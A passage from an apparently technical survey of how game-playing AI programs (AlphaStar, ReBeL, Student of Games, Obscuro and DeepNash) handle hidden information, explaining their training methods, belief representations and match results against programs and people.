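
The imitation agent ranked above 84% of human players. The researchers then improved it with reinforcement learning, in which the agent played full games and received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It sometimes received extra reward for following the build order, or the overall mix of units and buildings, from a human game. The other parts of the training objective, according to Vinyals and colleagues, were a penalty for departing from the imitation agent's action probabilities, a standard term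 that encourages varied actions, and the error of the value functions, which estimate future rewards. None of these terms compares a prediction with the enemy's hidden units.

An agent that plays only against its newest version can keep cycling through the same strategies, like the opener and the responder in Kuhn poker. The researchers therefore trained AlphaStar in a league that kept earlier versions as opponents. Half of a main agent's games were against past players, with those it found hardest to beat chosen more often. In the simplest version of the weighting rule, an opponent that the agent beats half the time appears five times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

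The league also contained "exploiters", agents that looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. In a smaller experiment, an agent trained only by self-play won an average of 46% of its games over the course of training against whichever earlier version of itself beat it most often. Mixing self-play with games against past players raised this to 71%.

A league like this probably also makes scouting more useful. If some opponents attack early and others build hidden air units, an agent has a reason to find out which kind it faces. If they all played alike, it could learn one good plan and follow it without scouting. Vinyals and colleagues did not test whether the league had this effect on AlphaStar's scouting.

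The full league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players.

### A value function that sees both sides

During training, AlphaStar's value functions also receive the opponent's observations. The part of the network that chooses actions never receives them, but they can still change what it learns.

Suppose an agent can either attack or wait, and the army hidden by the fog is equally likely to be weak or strong. Attacking wins 90% of games against the weak army and 30% against the strong one, while waiting wins 80% and 20%. Attacking is better in both cases, but the agent hasn't learned this yet, so it attacks half the time and waits the other half.

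Training makes an action more likely if the result was better than the value function predicted, and less likely if it was worse. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a value function given only the agent's side of the game predicts 0.55 in every game, while one given both sides predicts 0.85 against the weak army and 0.25 against the strong one.

If the agent attacks the strong army and loses, the result is 0.55 below the first value function's estimate but only 0.25 below the second's. Over many games, attacking receives the same average credit, +0.05, with either function. But the second reduces the variance of that credit from 0.24 to 0.15, so the agent can learn the right choice from fewer games.

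In this example, the extra information changes only the speed of learning. In AlphaStar it may also affect which actions get credit, because training partly relies on the estimated value of the next situation instead of waiting for the final result. If an attack damages an army that then retreats into the fog, a value function with information about both sides can reflect the gain immediately.

To benefit from this during play, the agent has to find signs in its own observations and memory that tend to go with a weak or strong enemy. The value function therefore indirectly trains the memory to keep such signs, without requiring it to identify hidden units.

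AlphaStar's training worked much better when the value function received the opponent's observations as well as the agent's own. Vinyals and colleagues tested this by training agents against a fixed set of opponents, with both sides playing Protoss on a single map. The agent won 82% of its games on average with the opponent's observations and 22% without them. The experiment was smaller than AlphaStar's full training, so the gap might have narrowed with more time. It also measured only wins, so the better agent may not have had a more accurate idea of what was in the fog.

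*Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Winter, 2021) lists an "omniscient value function" among the techniques that made it possible to train agents for another strategy game within hours on one graphics card.

### Results against people

AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. The final version played 30 rated games with each race:

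| AlphaStar's race | Games won | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 |

All three ratings were at the level of Grandmaster, the highest league, and AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players on the European server. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the games did not directly measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. AlphaStar's opponents didn't know who they were facing, so they had little chance to study its habits.

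The evidence about AlphaStar's scouting is mostly informal. In December 2018 an early version beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. That version could see details across the visible map without moving a camera. In January 2019 MaNa won a live game against a version that had to move the camera.

Accounts of MaNa's win over AlphaStar differ in emphasis. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on a StarCraft news site, credits his careful scouting and an army of Protoss units called Immortals, which defeated AlphaStar's mass of Stalkers. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* says that he found a way to exploit AlphaStar's obvious failure to manage its units sensibly. These accounts could both be true, but neither establishes whether AlphaStar misjudged what MaNa had or responded badly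 to it.

A later version won four of five games against Serral, the 2018 world champion. *AlphaStar impressive for RL progress not for AGI progress*, a forum assessment that reports this result, nevertheless concludes that AlphaStar had not mastered scouting or reacting to its opponent's actions. Other commenters replied that it did scout, but agreed that its scouting was weaker than the rest of its play. One recalled DeepMind showing it check for a Lair, a building that gives a Zerg player access to more advanced units.

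TLO, who worked with the team, gave a more favourable account of AlphaStar's final version. In a statement that Vinyals and colleagues published, he said that its control was excellent but not superhuman, and that it didn't always catch everything when he did several things at once. These misses could be due to where the camera was pointing as much as to what AlphaStar remembered or inferred.

### What the memory might contain

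After scouting a Lair, AlphaStar could change its plans without remembering anything, because a snapshot of the building would stay on its input list. It would be better evidence of memory if AlphaStar changed its plans after seeing a moving unit, provided the unit had been out of sight for some time and nothing else AlphaStar could see explained the change. Even then, the LSTM might hold only a record that the unit had appeared, with no estimate of how many more the enemy had built.

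Poor scouting is just as hard to interpret. AlphaStar might have had a good estimate of the enemy's army but never learned a suitable response, like the Facebook bot, whose tactics got worse even when it was given the true counts. It might also have learned not to scout because its strong economy and precise control won most games anyway.

Telling these explanations apart would require examining the LSTM itself. Vinyals and colleagues do not report trying to predict hidden units from its contents, though later researchers probed other recurrent agents in this way. An animation that DeepMind (2019) published with the first match results shows the network's activity during a game, along with its predicted outcome and planned buildings, but does not explain what the activity represents. *Navigating the landscape of multiplayer games*, a later paper, grouped 888 agents from the league by which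 others they beat, so it cannot show what any of them remembered.

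## Networks that take beliefs as input, 2020–2025

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, using a neural network to estimate the value of the positions where the search stops. It then trains the network on the results. From 2020, researchers at Facebook and DeepMind adapted this method to games with hidden information by adding both players' ranges to the network's input. Their programs, ReBeL and Student of Games, need a probability for every private state a player could be in, which is feasible in poker but not in Stratego. In 2025, a program for Fog of War chess avoided this problem by working with a sample of the possible positions.

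### Why AlphaZero's search fails

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets two points instead of one if either player chose Scissors. Player 1 chooses first and hides the choice. At equilibrium, both players choose Rock 40% of the time, Paper 40% and Scissors 20%, and each choice then earns zero points on average.

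An AlphaZero-style search would look one move ahead and give each of player 1's choices its equilibrium value. All three values are zero, so the search would rate always choosing Rock as highly as the 40/40/20 mixture, even though always choosing Rock loses a point every time to Paper. The values are correct only if player 1 already mixes the choices in the right proportions, and the search is supposed to find those proportions.

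Now let the value depend on the probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$ with which player 1 chooses Rock, Paper and Scissors. Player 2 knows these probabilities but not the choice, and picks the reply that is worst for player 1:

$$V(r,p,s) = \min\big(\underbrace{p-2s}_{\text{Rock}},\;\; \underbrace{2s-r}_{\text{Paper}},\;\; \underbrace{2r-2p}_{\text{Scissors}}\big)$$

Always choosing Rock gives −1, and choosing each option a third of the time gives −1/3. Only the equilibrium mixture gives zero, which is the maximum.

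Player 1 can also use the separate values of the three choices to improve. If player 1 chooses each option a third of the time, player 2's best reply is Rock. Against Rock, player 1's Rock is worth 0, Paper 1 and Scissors −2, so player 1 should choose Paper more often and Scissors less. ReBeL's network likewise gives a value for every hand a player might hold. Brown and colleagues proved that these values describe the slope of the overall value function, which has no lower peaks where a search could get stuck.

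### Public belief states

The same paper describes a card game in which a referee deals each player one of 52 cards, and only the referee looks at them. On each turn, the player announces the probabilities with which they would fold, call or raise with each possible card, 156 numbers in all. The referee looks at the player's actual card and picks an action at random, using the probabilities announced for that card. Everyone can then use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each player is to hold each card.

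Nobody in this game has any private information. Its state consists of the actions so far and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player, and both players know all of it. Brown and colleagues call such a state a public belief state. For two players it can be written as

$$\beta = (s_{\text{pub}},\, b_1,\, b_2)$$

where $s_{\text{pub}}$ is the public state and $b_i$ gives a probability for each private state that player $i$ could be in. In poker, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the two ranges. In chess, each would have a single entry equal to 1.

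Real poker players announce nothing, but their game is strategically identical to the version with announcements if they know each other's policies. Brown and colleagues assume this during training. One argument for the assumption is that an opponent would work out the policy after enough play. Under this assumption, in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, every public belief state has a single value for each player, just as a chess position does. DeepStack's value network had already relied on this property.

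### ReBeL's training loop

ReBeL trains its network by repeating four steps:

1. It starts from a public belief state, at first the one right after the deal, and builds the part of the game that comes next. In poker this extends to the end of the betting round.
2. It solves that part with many iterations of CFR. In each iteration, the current policies determine both players' ranges at every point where the search stops, and the network estimates each hand's value given those ranges.
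3. It averages the values of the hands at the starting point over all the iterations. The starting belief and these averages become a training example for the network.
4. It picks one iteration at random and follows that iteration's policies to a point where the search stops, except that one player acts at random a quarter of the time. The belief at that point becomes the next starting belief, and the loop continues until the hand ends.

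The network's first estimates are useless, but the last betting round ends in real payoffs, so ReBeL can solve that round without using them. The network learns the values at the end of the previous round from those solutions, and accurate values gradually spread back to the start of the game. ReBeL picks a random iteration in step 4 because CFR's policies keep changing as it runs, and the network has to give good values for the beliefs that arise during the run as well as the final ones.

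DeepStack's developers had trained their networks on randomly generated ranges. Brown and colleagues compare this to learning Go from boards with randomly placed stones. They tested training on random ranges in a simplified hold'em where both players automatically call in the first two rounds. Without DeepStack's grouping of similar hands, the network learned nothing useful. ReBeL, which trained through self-play, was about as hard to exploit as a policy from 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game. Top poker programs typically use between 100 and 1,000 iterations.

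For full hold'em, ReBeL's network has 2,660 inputs. Of these, 2,652 are the probabilities of each player's 1,326 possible hands, and the other eight describe the shared cards, the pot and the players' turns. The network doesn't group any hands. Ninety machines, each with eight graphics processors, generated the training data.

### Playing someone whose policy is unknown

In training, ReBeL plays both sides, so it can compute the ranges exactly. Against a person, it has to assume the opponent's policy, and treating one assumed policy as fact would make it exploitable, as unsafe solving did in Coin Toss.

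ReBeL's solution, as in training, is to pick a random iteration of CFR and assume that everyone has followed that iteration's policies. The resulting reply may be poor, such as always choosing Rock in the modified rock-paper-scissors, but an opponent can't predict which iteration ReBeL will pick. Brown and colleagues proved that the replies average out to an approximate equilibrium if the value network is accurate. The belief ReBeL uses for a particular decision can therefore be quite wrong about the opponent without making ReBeL exploitable.

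The proof doesn't cover the program that played full hold'em. To save computation, that program used a modified search that Brown and colleagues have not shown to be sound. It beat Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 poker competition winner, by 9 ± 4 mbb/g, while a version with the standard search lost by 10 ± 3.

### Results in poker and Liar's Dice

ReBeL beat Slumbot by 45 ± 5 mbb/g. The ± is one standard error, as in the Baby Tartanian8 result. ReBeL also beat local best response, a testing program, by 881 ± 94 mbb/g, although Brown and colleagues made that program call throughout the first two betting rounds.

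Dong Kim, one of the four professionals who had played Libratus, played 7,500 hands against ReBeL. He lost by 165 ± 69 mbb/g after a correction for luck, which gives a 95% interval from about 30 to 300. ReBeL was probably better than Kim, but he was its only human opponent. He had lost to Libratus by 29 mbb/g, with an estimated standard error of 78, so the two matches can't show which program was stronger.

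Brown and colleagues also tested ReBeL on Liar's Dice. Each player rolls dice in secret, and the players take turns making higher and higher claims about how many dice on the table show a certain face, until one challenges the other. The game is small enough to measure exploitability. ReBeL looked two moves ahead, and both methods used 1,024 iterations of CFR:

| Dice per player | Possible rolls per player | Exploitability, CFR on the whole game | Exploitability, ReBeL |
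|---|---|---|---|
| One with five faces | 5 | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| One with six faces | 6 | 0.002 | 0.024 |
| Two with three faces | 9 | 0.002 | 0.017 |

ReBeL's figures are upper bounds. It came close to equilibrium in each version, but solving the whole game worked better where that was possible.

### Student of Games

ReBeL's guarantee requires the same search during play as in training. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2023) removed this restriction by using DeepStack's method of re-solving with stored values. The program can search much further during play than it did in training. The same algorithm plays chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard.

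Student of Games starts with a small tree of possible continuations and expands it during the search, instead of searching to a fixed depth. It alternates between running CFR on the current tree and adding new public states where the current policy and the network's estimates suggest that they matter most. It also saves some of the belief states that the network evaluated during a search, solves them separately, and trains the network on the answers.

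In Scotland Yard, one player, Mr. X, moves secretly around a map of London while detectives try to catch him within 24 rounds. They see what kind of transport he takes for each move but learn his location only in certain rounds. Their belief is about where he is now, which changes as he moves. Mr. X can see everything, but he has to consider where the detectives think he might be.

Hidden moves complicate re-solving. DeepStack could reuse its stored values after any bet because the opponent's bets were visible and its last search had already included the opponent's turn. In Scotland Yard, the last search may not have reached the current public state. If it hasn't, Student of Games solves forward from the nearest earlier state that the search included. It gives equal weight to the opponent's range from the previous search and the range produced by the opponent's opt-out choices.

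Student of Games won 55% of 2,000 Scotland Yard games against PimBot, the strongest earlier program, even when PimBot ran 10 million simulations per move and Student of Games ran only 400. A result this far above 50% over that many games is very unlikely to be luck. PimBot guesses complete positions and searches them, a method that isn't guaranteed to approach the best strategy. It played no better with 10 million simulations than with one million.

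The poker result was weaker. Student of Games beat Slumbot by 7 ± 3 mbb/g over 3.1 million hands, far less than ReBeL's 45 or the 176 of the poker specialist Supremus. (The paper calls the ±3 a 95% interval in its text but one standard error in its table of results. The win rate is above zero either way.) Local best response lost to Student of Games by 434 mbb/g when allowed only to fold or call. The program was also weaker than AlphaZero at games without hidden information, winning only 2 of 400 Go games against one version. Schmid and colleagues suspect that CFR is less efficient than AlphaZero's search in such games.

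### One number for every private state

ReBeL and Student of Games both need a list of every private state a player could be in. For each state, the network takes a probability and returns a value, and the search computes a policy. The list has 1,326 entries per player in two-player hold'em, but it would need more than $10^{33}$ in Stratego.

Grouping similar set-ups would shorten the list but lose information, as it did in the older poker programs. Schmid and colleagues suggest training a model to generate plausible game situations and searching only those. Brown and colleagues point out that ReBeL's method would also be impractical for Recon Chess, a variant with hidden pieces, because the players have so little information in common.

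### What two chess players both know

Fog of War chess, also known as dark chess, has the same problem. Players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. They get no warning of check, and the first to capture the enemy king wins.

In poker, the public state limits what either player could believe, since both know there are at most about 1.6 million ways to deal two hands from the deck. In Fog of War chess, the players see different squares, and neither knows exactly what the other sees. To list everything that might matter, a program would start with the positions it considers possible. It would add the positions the opponent might consider possible in each of those, then the positions it might itself consider possible in each of the new ones, and so on. This full list is the common-knowledge set.

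Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, show how large the common-knowledge set can become. If every pawn is blocked and both players shuffle their other pieces behind the pawns, each side can arrange those pieces in about $2 \times 10^9$ ways, so one player may have to consider that many positions. The common-knowledge set contains every combination of the two sides' arrangements, or about $4 \times 10^{18}$ positions. Even after two moves each, two positions with almost nothing in common can be linked by a chain of nine "I think that you think" steps.

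### How Obscuro samples positions

Zhang and Sandholm's program, Obscuro, keeps a list of every position consistent with its observations and never computes the common-knowledge set. It assigns no probabilities to the positions, so the list is a policy-independent belief. In a sample of 1,000 games, the list averaged 17,264 positions.

The list of possible positions is still too long to analyse in full on every move. Obscuro first keeps the positions from its previous search that are still possible. If there are fewer than 256, it adds others from the list at random until it has 256 or runs out. Each unused position is equally likely to be chosen, however strangely the opponent would have had to play to reach it.

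In each newly added position, Obscuro assumes that the opponent can see the whole board. This is pessimistic, but it avoids working out what the opponent might be unsure about. If Obscuro assumed this everywhere, it would gain nothing by bluffing. But positions kept from the previous search preserve the opponent's uncertainty, and Obscuro does bluff. In one game against itself, it captured a piece with an undefended bishop. The opponent could not safely take the bishop because it could not see Obscuro's queen.

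Obscuro also keeps positions from the previous search that it knows are false but the opponent might consider possible. It drops positions further along the chain of "I think that you think", which can in principle make its strategy worse because a dropped position may affect the right decision. In *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021), Zhang and Sandholm tested an earlier form of the method on medium-sized games and found that it always reduced exploitability in the practical ones. Kubicek and colleagues later used a narrower version that starts only from situations consistent with one player's information.

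### What Obscuro assumes about the opponent

Obscuro looks for an approximate equilibrium and doesn't model its particular opponent. It gives the simulated opponent an opt-out like DeepStack's, but first assigns a weight to each thing the opponent might know. It spreads half of the weight evenly and bases the other half on the policy that its previous search found for the opponent.

Zhang and Sandholm measured how much this estimate of the opponent's behaviour helps. Over 10,000 games, Obscuro scored 53.3% against a copy that spread all the weight evenly. The gain is small but too large to be luck. It may be small partly because the opponent can opt out whatever the weights are, and because Obscuro uses the weights only when it can't find a strategy that satisfies all of the opt-out limits. When it can find one, it switches to Maxmargin, the method tested in Coin Toss, which doesn't need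 the weights.

Where its search stops, Obscuro uses Stockfish 14, an ordinary chess program, rather than a network that takes beliefs as input. Stockfish evaluates the position as if both players could see it. The same shortcut fails in rock-paper-scissors, because the value doesn't depend on what the players believe. Obscuro searches about 11 moves ahead on average, counting each player's moves separately, so much of the bluffing and guessing happens before it needs Stockfish's estimate. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge the problem and suggest training an evaluation function for the game itself.

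### Obscuro's matches

Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 program, previously the strongest. With a simple count of pieces and visible squares in place of Stockfish, Obscuro still scored 55% against it. The better search was therefore enough to win, but Stockfish accounted for much of the margin.

Obscuro won 97 of 100 completed games against people rated between 1450 and 2006 on chess.com. The researchers excluded another 17 for reasons such as lost connections and opponents who were clearly losing on purpose. They then invited the site's top-ranked player, rated 2318, to play 20 games over two days. Obscuro won 16 and lost 4.

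If the two had been equally strong, the chance of a result at least this lopsided would have been about 1.2%. Obscuro was therefore probably the better player, but 20 games leave the size of its advantage uncertain. A 95% interval for its chance of winning a game runs from about 56% to 94%. It played these games on a desktop computer with a six-core processor.

Obscuro has to keep every possible position in memory, so in this form it could not play Stratego. Zhang and Sandholm suggest that sampling positions according to a model of the opponent's behaviour, instead of uniformly, would make the method stronger and extend it to larger games. The Stratego program Ataraxos later sampled hidden pieces from a trained network.

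## DeepNash and hidden pieces in Stratego, 2022

DeepMind's DeepNash reached expert level at Stratego without searching ahead or using a recurrent memory. On each turn, a neural network receives a description of the board and returns a probability for each possible move. The program then picks a move according to those probabilities.

Stratego has far too many set-ups for the methods of ReBeL and Student of Games, and DeepNash uses nothing similar. In DeepMind's announcement, Perolat and colleagues call the program "model-free", meaning that it does not explicitly model the opponent's hidden pieces. They argue that such modelling would be ineffective, if not impossible, early in a game, when a player knows very little about the opponent's pieces.

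DeepNash still receives some probabilities about hidden pieces. A simple calculation from the rules supplies them, and the network has to learn everything else.

### What the network receives

The network's main inputs are:

| Input | Contents |
|---|---|
| Own pieces | The type and position of each of DeepNash's pieces |
| Table for the opponent's pieces | For each piece, the probability that it is each of the 12 types |
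| Table for DeepNash's own pieces | The same probabilities, as the opponent could work them out |
| History | The last 40 moves |

The table for DeepNash's own pieces shows how much it has revealed about them. Suppose one of its Scouts has moved, but only one square at a time. The opponent can deduce only that the piece isn't a Bomb or the Flag, so the table gives it some chance of being the Marshal. This signals to the network that a bluff is still possible. If the Scout then crosses several squares in one move, the table shows that it is certain to be a Scout.

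DeepNash's network is a U-Net, a design first used on medical images. It condenses the 10 × 10 board into coarser grids, which combine information from distant squares, then expands these back to full size. Shortcuts carry fine detail from the condensing layers to the expanding ones. Separate output layers place the pieces before the game, choose a piece to move, choose its destination and estimate who will win.

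A U-Net is a feed-forward network, so it carries nothing over from one turn to the next. (The preprint's section on training mentions an "(LSTM) state", but Perolat and colleagues describe no recurrent layer in the network itself. The phrase may come from training software that also handles recurrent networks.)

### How the rules fill in the table

The tables are policy-independent. They treat every arrangement of the hidden pieces as equally likely if it fits the moves and battles so far. Suppose the opponent has $u$ hidden pieces that have never moved. Let $n_t$ be the number of hidden pieces of type $t$, and $N$ the number of hidden pieces of all the movable types together. For a hidden piece that has moved, the probability of each movable type is

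$$P(t \mid \text{moved}) = \frac{n_t}{N}$$

For a piece that has not moved, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{Bomb}) = \frac{n_{\text{Bomb}}}{u}, \qquad P(\text{Flag}) = \frac{1}{u}, \qquad P(t) = \left(1 - \frac{n_{\text{Bomb}} + 1}{u}\right)\frac{n_t}{N} \ \text{ for a movable type } t$$

If the opponent's first move takes a piece one square, that piece has an 8/33 chance, about 24%, of being a Scout. The other 39 pieces must include all six Bombs, so each one's chance of being a Bomb rises from 6/40, or 15%, to 6/39, or 15.4%.

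The effect is larger later in the game. Suppose the opponent has 20 hidden pieces, including all six Bombs and the Flag, and ten of the 20 have moved. The Bombs and the Flag must be among the ten that have not moved, so each unmoved piece has a 6/10 chance of being a Bomb. If the Marshal is also hidden, each moved piece has a 1/13 chance (7.7%) of being the Marshal, and each unmoved piece has a 3/10 × 1/13 chance (2.3%).

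The formula printed in the preprint's supplement instead assigns each unmoved piece in this example a Bomb probability of 0.3, the result of dividing the six Bombs among all 20 hidden pieces. But Perolat and colleagues state that the probabilities for a type should add up to the number of pieces of that type still in play. At 0.3 each, the probabilities for the ten unmoved pieces add up to three Bombs rather than the correct six, which requires 0.6 each.

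This looks like a misprint. Even if the program had used the printed formula, it would have mattered little, because the table would still show which pieces could be Bombs, and the network could learn to count them and correct the figure.

### What the table leaves out

The table ignores how players behave, and most of the useful evidence in Stratego comes from behaviour. When a hidden piece chases a Colonel that both players can identify, it is probably the General or the Marshal, the two pieces that outrank a Colonel. But the table doesn't change, because the rules allow any movable piece to chase a Colonel.

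Suppose the General is gone and the opponent's other 32 movable pieces are all still hidden. The table gives the chasing piece a 1/32 chance of being the Marshal, or 3%, and an 8/32 chance of being a Scout. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that this opponent would always chase the Colonel with the Marshal, would do so with a Scout one time in 20, and would never do so with any other piece. By Bayes' rule,

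$$P(\text{Marshal} \mid \text{chase}) = \frac{1 \times 1}{1 \times 1 + 8 \times \tfrac{1}{20}} \approx 71\%$$

If the opponent instead bluffs with a Scout one time in four, the answer falls to 33%. The correct belief depends on how often the opponent bluffs, as it does with the bet in Kuhn poker.

DeepNash never makes this calculation. Its policy could in principle supply the probabilities for an opponent that plays like itself, but the program would have to run the network from the opponent's side of the board at every past move for each set-up it considered. Instead, training adjusts the network until its moves tend to win. If fleeing from a chasing piece wins more games than standing still, the network will learn to flee, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to a 71% chance that the piece is the Marshal.

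The table also leaves out the opponent's habits in arranging the pieces. The network can use these habits as long as a piece hasn't moved, because the piece is still on its starting square. It may also learn which pieces tend to be placed together, such as Bombs around a Flag.

The network learns all this from games against itself, so it may misread a person who bluffs more or less often than DeepNash does.

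### Evidence that is more than 40 moves old

A game of Stratego often lasts hundreds of moves, so the 40-move history covers only a small part of it. The tables preserve deductions from the rules for longer. If a battle revealed the opponent's General 200 moves ago and the General is still on the board, the tables still show which piece it is. They also still rule out Bomb and Flag for every piece that has ever moved.

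Evidence from an opponent's behaviour stays in DeepNash's input for only 40 moves. Suppose an opposing piece backs away from DeepNash's Major, and both players know that it is a Major. The retreating piece is probably weaker than a Major, or else one the opponent wants to keep secret. But no rule forces a strong piece to attack, so the retreat doesn't change the table of what each hidden piece could be. The retreat appears only in the move history, which drops it after 40 moves.

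Another game could reach the same position, with the same tables and the same last 40 moves, without the piece ever having retreated. The network receives identical inputs in both games, so it must give identical move probabilities, however it was trained. An LSTM like AlphaStar's could respond differently if it had learned to remember the retreat.

A moved piece's starting square is lost in the same way, because none of the inputs in the table above records it permanently. Some traces may remain on the board. For example, if DeepNash sent a piece to chase the retreating one, the pursuer's position still reflects the retreat.

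Perolat and colleagues acknowledge that the input sometimes contains too little history. In its test games, DeepNash also used a hand-written "memory heuristic" that edited the tables according to assumptions about how players behave, so those tables were not purely policy-independent. The edits can preserve useful evidence, but they remove the guarantee that the table never excludes the truth, because a player who behaves unusually may violate the assumptions.

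Sokota and colleagues later gave their own Stratego program inputs that permanently record which pieces have threatened or retreated from a particular type of piece, and where each piece started.

### Regularised Nash dynamics

DeepNash learned entirely through self-play, using regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD). R-NaD penalises each player for moving away from a reference policy, so that the two sides don't cycle as they did in Kuhn poker.

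If a player takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ and the opponent takes action $b$ with probability $\pi'(b)$, R-NaD replaces the player's reward $r$ with

$$r \;-\; \eta \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} \;+\; \eta \log\frac{\pi'(b)}{\pi'_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A player receives less reward for an action it takes more often than the reference policy does. The last term adds the opponent's penalty to the player's reward, so one side's gain still equals the other's loss.

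With the penalty in place, the two players settle on a stable pair of policies instead of cycling. The penalty changes the rewards, so this pair isn't an equilibrium of the original game. R-NaD makes it the new reference and repeats the process. Over successive stages, the reference policies approach an equilibrium of the original game, and the penalty for playing that equilibrium shrinks toward zero.

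Perolat and colleagues illustrate the method with matching pennies, a game in which two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins a point if the choices are the same and loses a point if they differ. At equilibrium, each player chooses heads half the time.

Suppose that $\eta$ is 0.5, and that in the first reference policies the matcher chooses heads 90% of the time and the opponent 50%. Solving for the stable pair at each stage gives:

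| | Matcher chooses heads | Opponent chooses heads |
|---|---|---|
| First reference | 90% | 50% |
| After stage 1 | 62% | 28% |
| After stage 2 | 43% | 41% |
| After stage 3 | 45% | 51% |
| After stage 4 | 49% | 52% |

In the first stage, the penalty pulls the matcher towards heads, so the opponent chooses tails more often. The matcher then wins less often with heads, and its probability of choosing heads falls from 90% to 62%. The policies still circle the equilibrium from one stage to the next, but each circle is smaller than the last.

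One can solve each stage exactly in matching pennies, but in Stratego the network can only approximate the solution, so DeepNash's policy is at best close to an equilibrium. Stratego is also far too large for anyone to compute how exploitable that policy is.

According to Sokota and colleagues, DeepNash trained on about 5.5 billion games. Perolat and colleagues reported using 1,024 nodes of Google's specialised processors, and one of them recalled that training took between two and three months. From these figures, Sokota and colleagues estimate that the training cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

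An equilibrium policy also limits what opponents can learn from DeepNash's moves. If DeepNash always put its Marshal in the same place or always chased with the same type of piece, opponents could use Bayes' rule to infer its hidden pieces effectively. Perolat and colleagues report that it varies its set-ups and chooses at random between moves that seem equally good.

### Results against programs and people

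DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against earlier Stratego programs, including several winners of the Computer Stratego World Championship. These programs were too weak to show much about how strong DeepNash was. Sokota and colleagues later tested their own program against five older bots and won 97 to 99 of 100 games against each. They concluded that the comparison was useful only as a sanity check.

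The main evidence comes from Gravon, a website where people play Stratego and other board games. In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games there (84%), which put it in the site's top three both for the year and for all time. If the games were independent, a 95% interval for its chance of winning is about 71% to 92%.

Sokota and colleagues give several reasons why these results make DeepNash look stronger than it was. They describe its opponents as far below the level of the top human players. By 2022 most players had left Gravon, and its final ranking for that year lists only 25 people. The opponents also didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for the kinds of mistakes programs make. And they didn't know that DeepNash's strategy was fixed, so they didn't know they could exploit a weakness found in one game again in the next.

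Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, so they had an interest in making this case, but the small number of ranked players supports it. If nobody tries to exploit a program, its win rate is also weak evidence of how exploitable it is.

DeepNash also played visitors at the 2023 Stratego World Championship. Sokota and colleagues, citing the site Stratego News, give its record as 19 wins and 9 losses. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it, including Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who worked on DeepNash, had said in the 2022 announcement that he expected it to do very well at the World Championship.

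A win rate of 68% is respectable at such an event, and with so few games, the difference from 84% could be due to chance. The losses to the highest-ranked players are more informative and, together with the Gravon games, suggest that DeepNash was a strong expert but weaker than the best human players.

### Positions that look like reasoning about hidden pieces

Perolat and colleagues also describe individual positions from DeepNash's games with people. In one, DeepNash had lost a Major and a Colonel, while its opponent still had every piece of those ranks or higher. In exchange, DeepNash had identified the opponent's Marshal, General, one Colonel and two Majors, and its own strongest pieces were still hidden. The network valued the position at 0.403 on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Ignoring draws, that is a (1 + 0.403)/2, or 70%, chance of winning. DeepNash went on to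 win.

The network had evidently learned that knowing the opponent's pieces can be worth more than having stronger ones. It could reach this valuation without guessing any hidden piece, because the first table gave the identities of the five enemy pieces with certainty and the second showed that the opponent could not identify DeepNash's best pieces. The network only had to learn that players in such positions tend to win. One victory is also too little evidence to tell whether the 70% estimate was right.

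In another position, DeepNash could have captured an enemy piece with its General, the piece ranked 9, but did not. A battle reveals both pieces, so the opponent would have learned which piece was the General and could then have hunted it with the Marshal. Avoiding that risk is a plausible reason for not making the capture, and a good one. Here too, the second table in the network's input already recorded that the General was still hidden.

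In one game, DeepNash bluffed by using a hidden Scout, one of the weakest pieces, to chase a Colonel it had already identified. DeepNash had lost its General, so the human opponent concluded that the pursuer was most likely the Marshal. The opponent tried to lure it into an ambush by the Spy, which can capture the Marshal if it attacks first. This exposed the Spy, and DeepNash captured it.

The opponent made a reasonable but wrong inference, of the kind that Bayes' rule describes. DeepNash may have made no inference. During training, it would have played a great many positions in which a hidden Scout stood near a known Colonel. If chasing the Colonel led to more wins than the alternatives, R-NaD made chasing more likely. The finished network could then bluff by recognising this kind of position, without estimating what the opponent would think.

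Perolat and colleagues picked these positions because they were interesting, so the examples don't show how often DeepNash tried similar bluffs or how often they failed. A count would show whether bluffing worked, but not what the network had represented.

### Testing for a belief

A better test would compare pairs of positions that differ only in recent history. In one position, an enemy piece has just retreated from a Major, while in the other it has reached the same square for no obvious reason. If DeepNash's move probabilities differ in a sensible direction, the network must be using the retreat as evidence about the piece's rank.

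Even then, the network might be attacking because it estimates that the piece is weak, or because it has learned a direct link between retreats and attacks. To tell which, researchers could train a probe to predict the types of hidden pieces from the network's internal activations. The probe would have to do better than the table, because the network receives the table as input and may simply be passing it along. It would also have to do better than a model of similar size trained directly on the table and the 40-move history, since otherwise the probe itself might be making the inference.

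Outside researchers are unlikely to run such tests on DeepNash. When Sokota and colleagues proposed a match between the two programs, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works. The training method, R-NaD, is still available in OpenSpiel, a software library for game research, which lists it under *Available algorithms*. But anyone who wanted to examine a similar network would first have to train one.

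## Ataraxos and the measured value of a learned belief, 2025–2026

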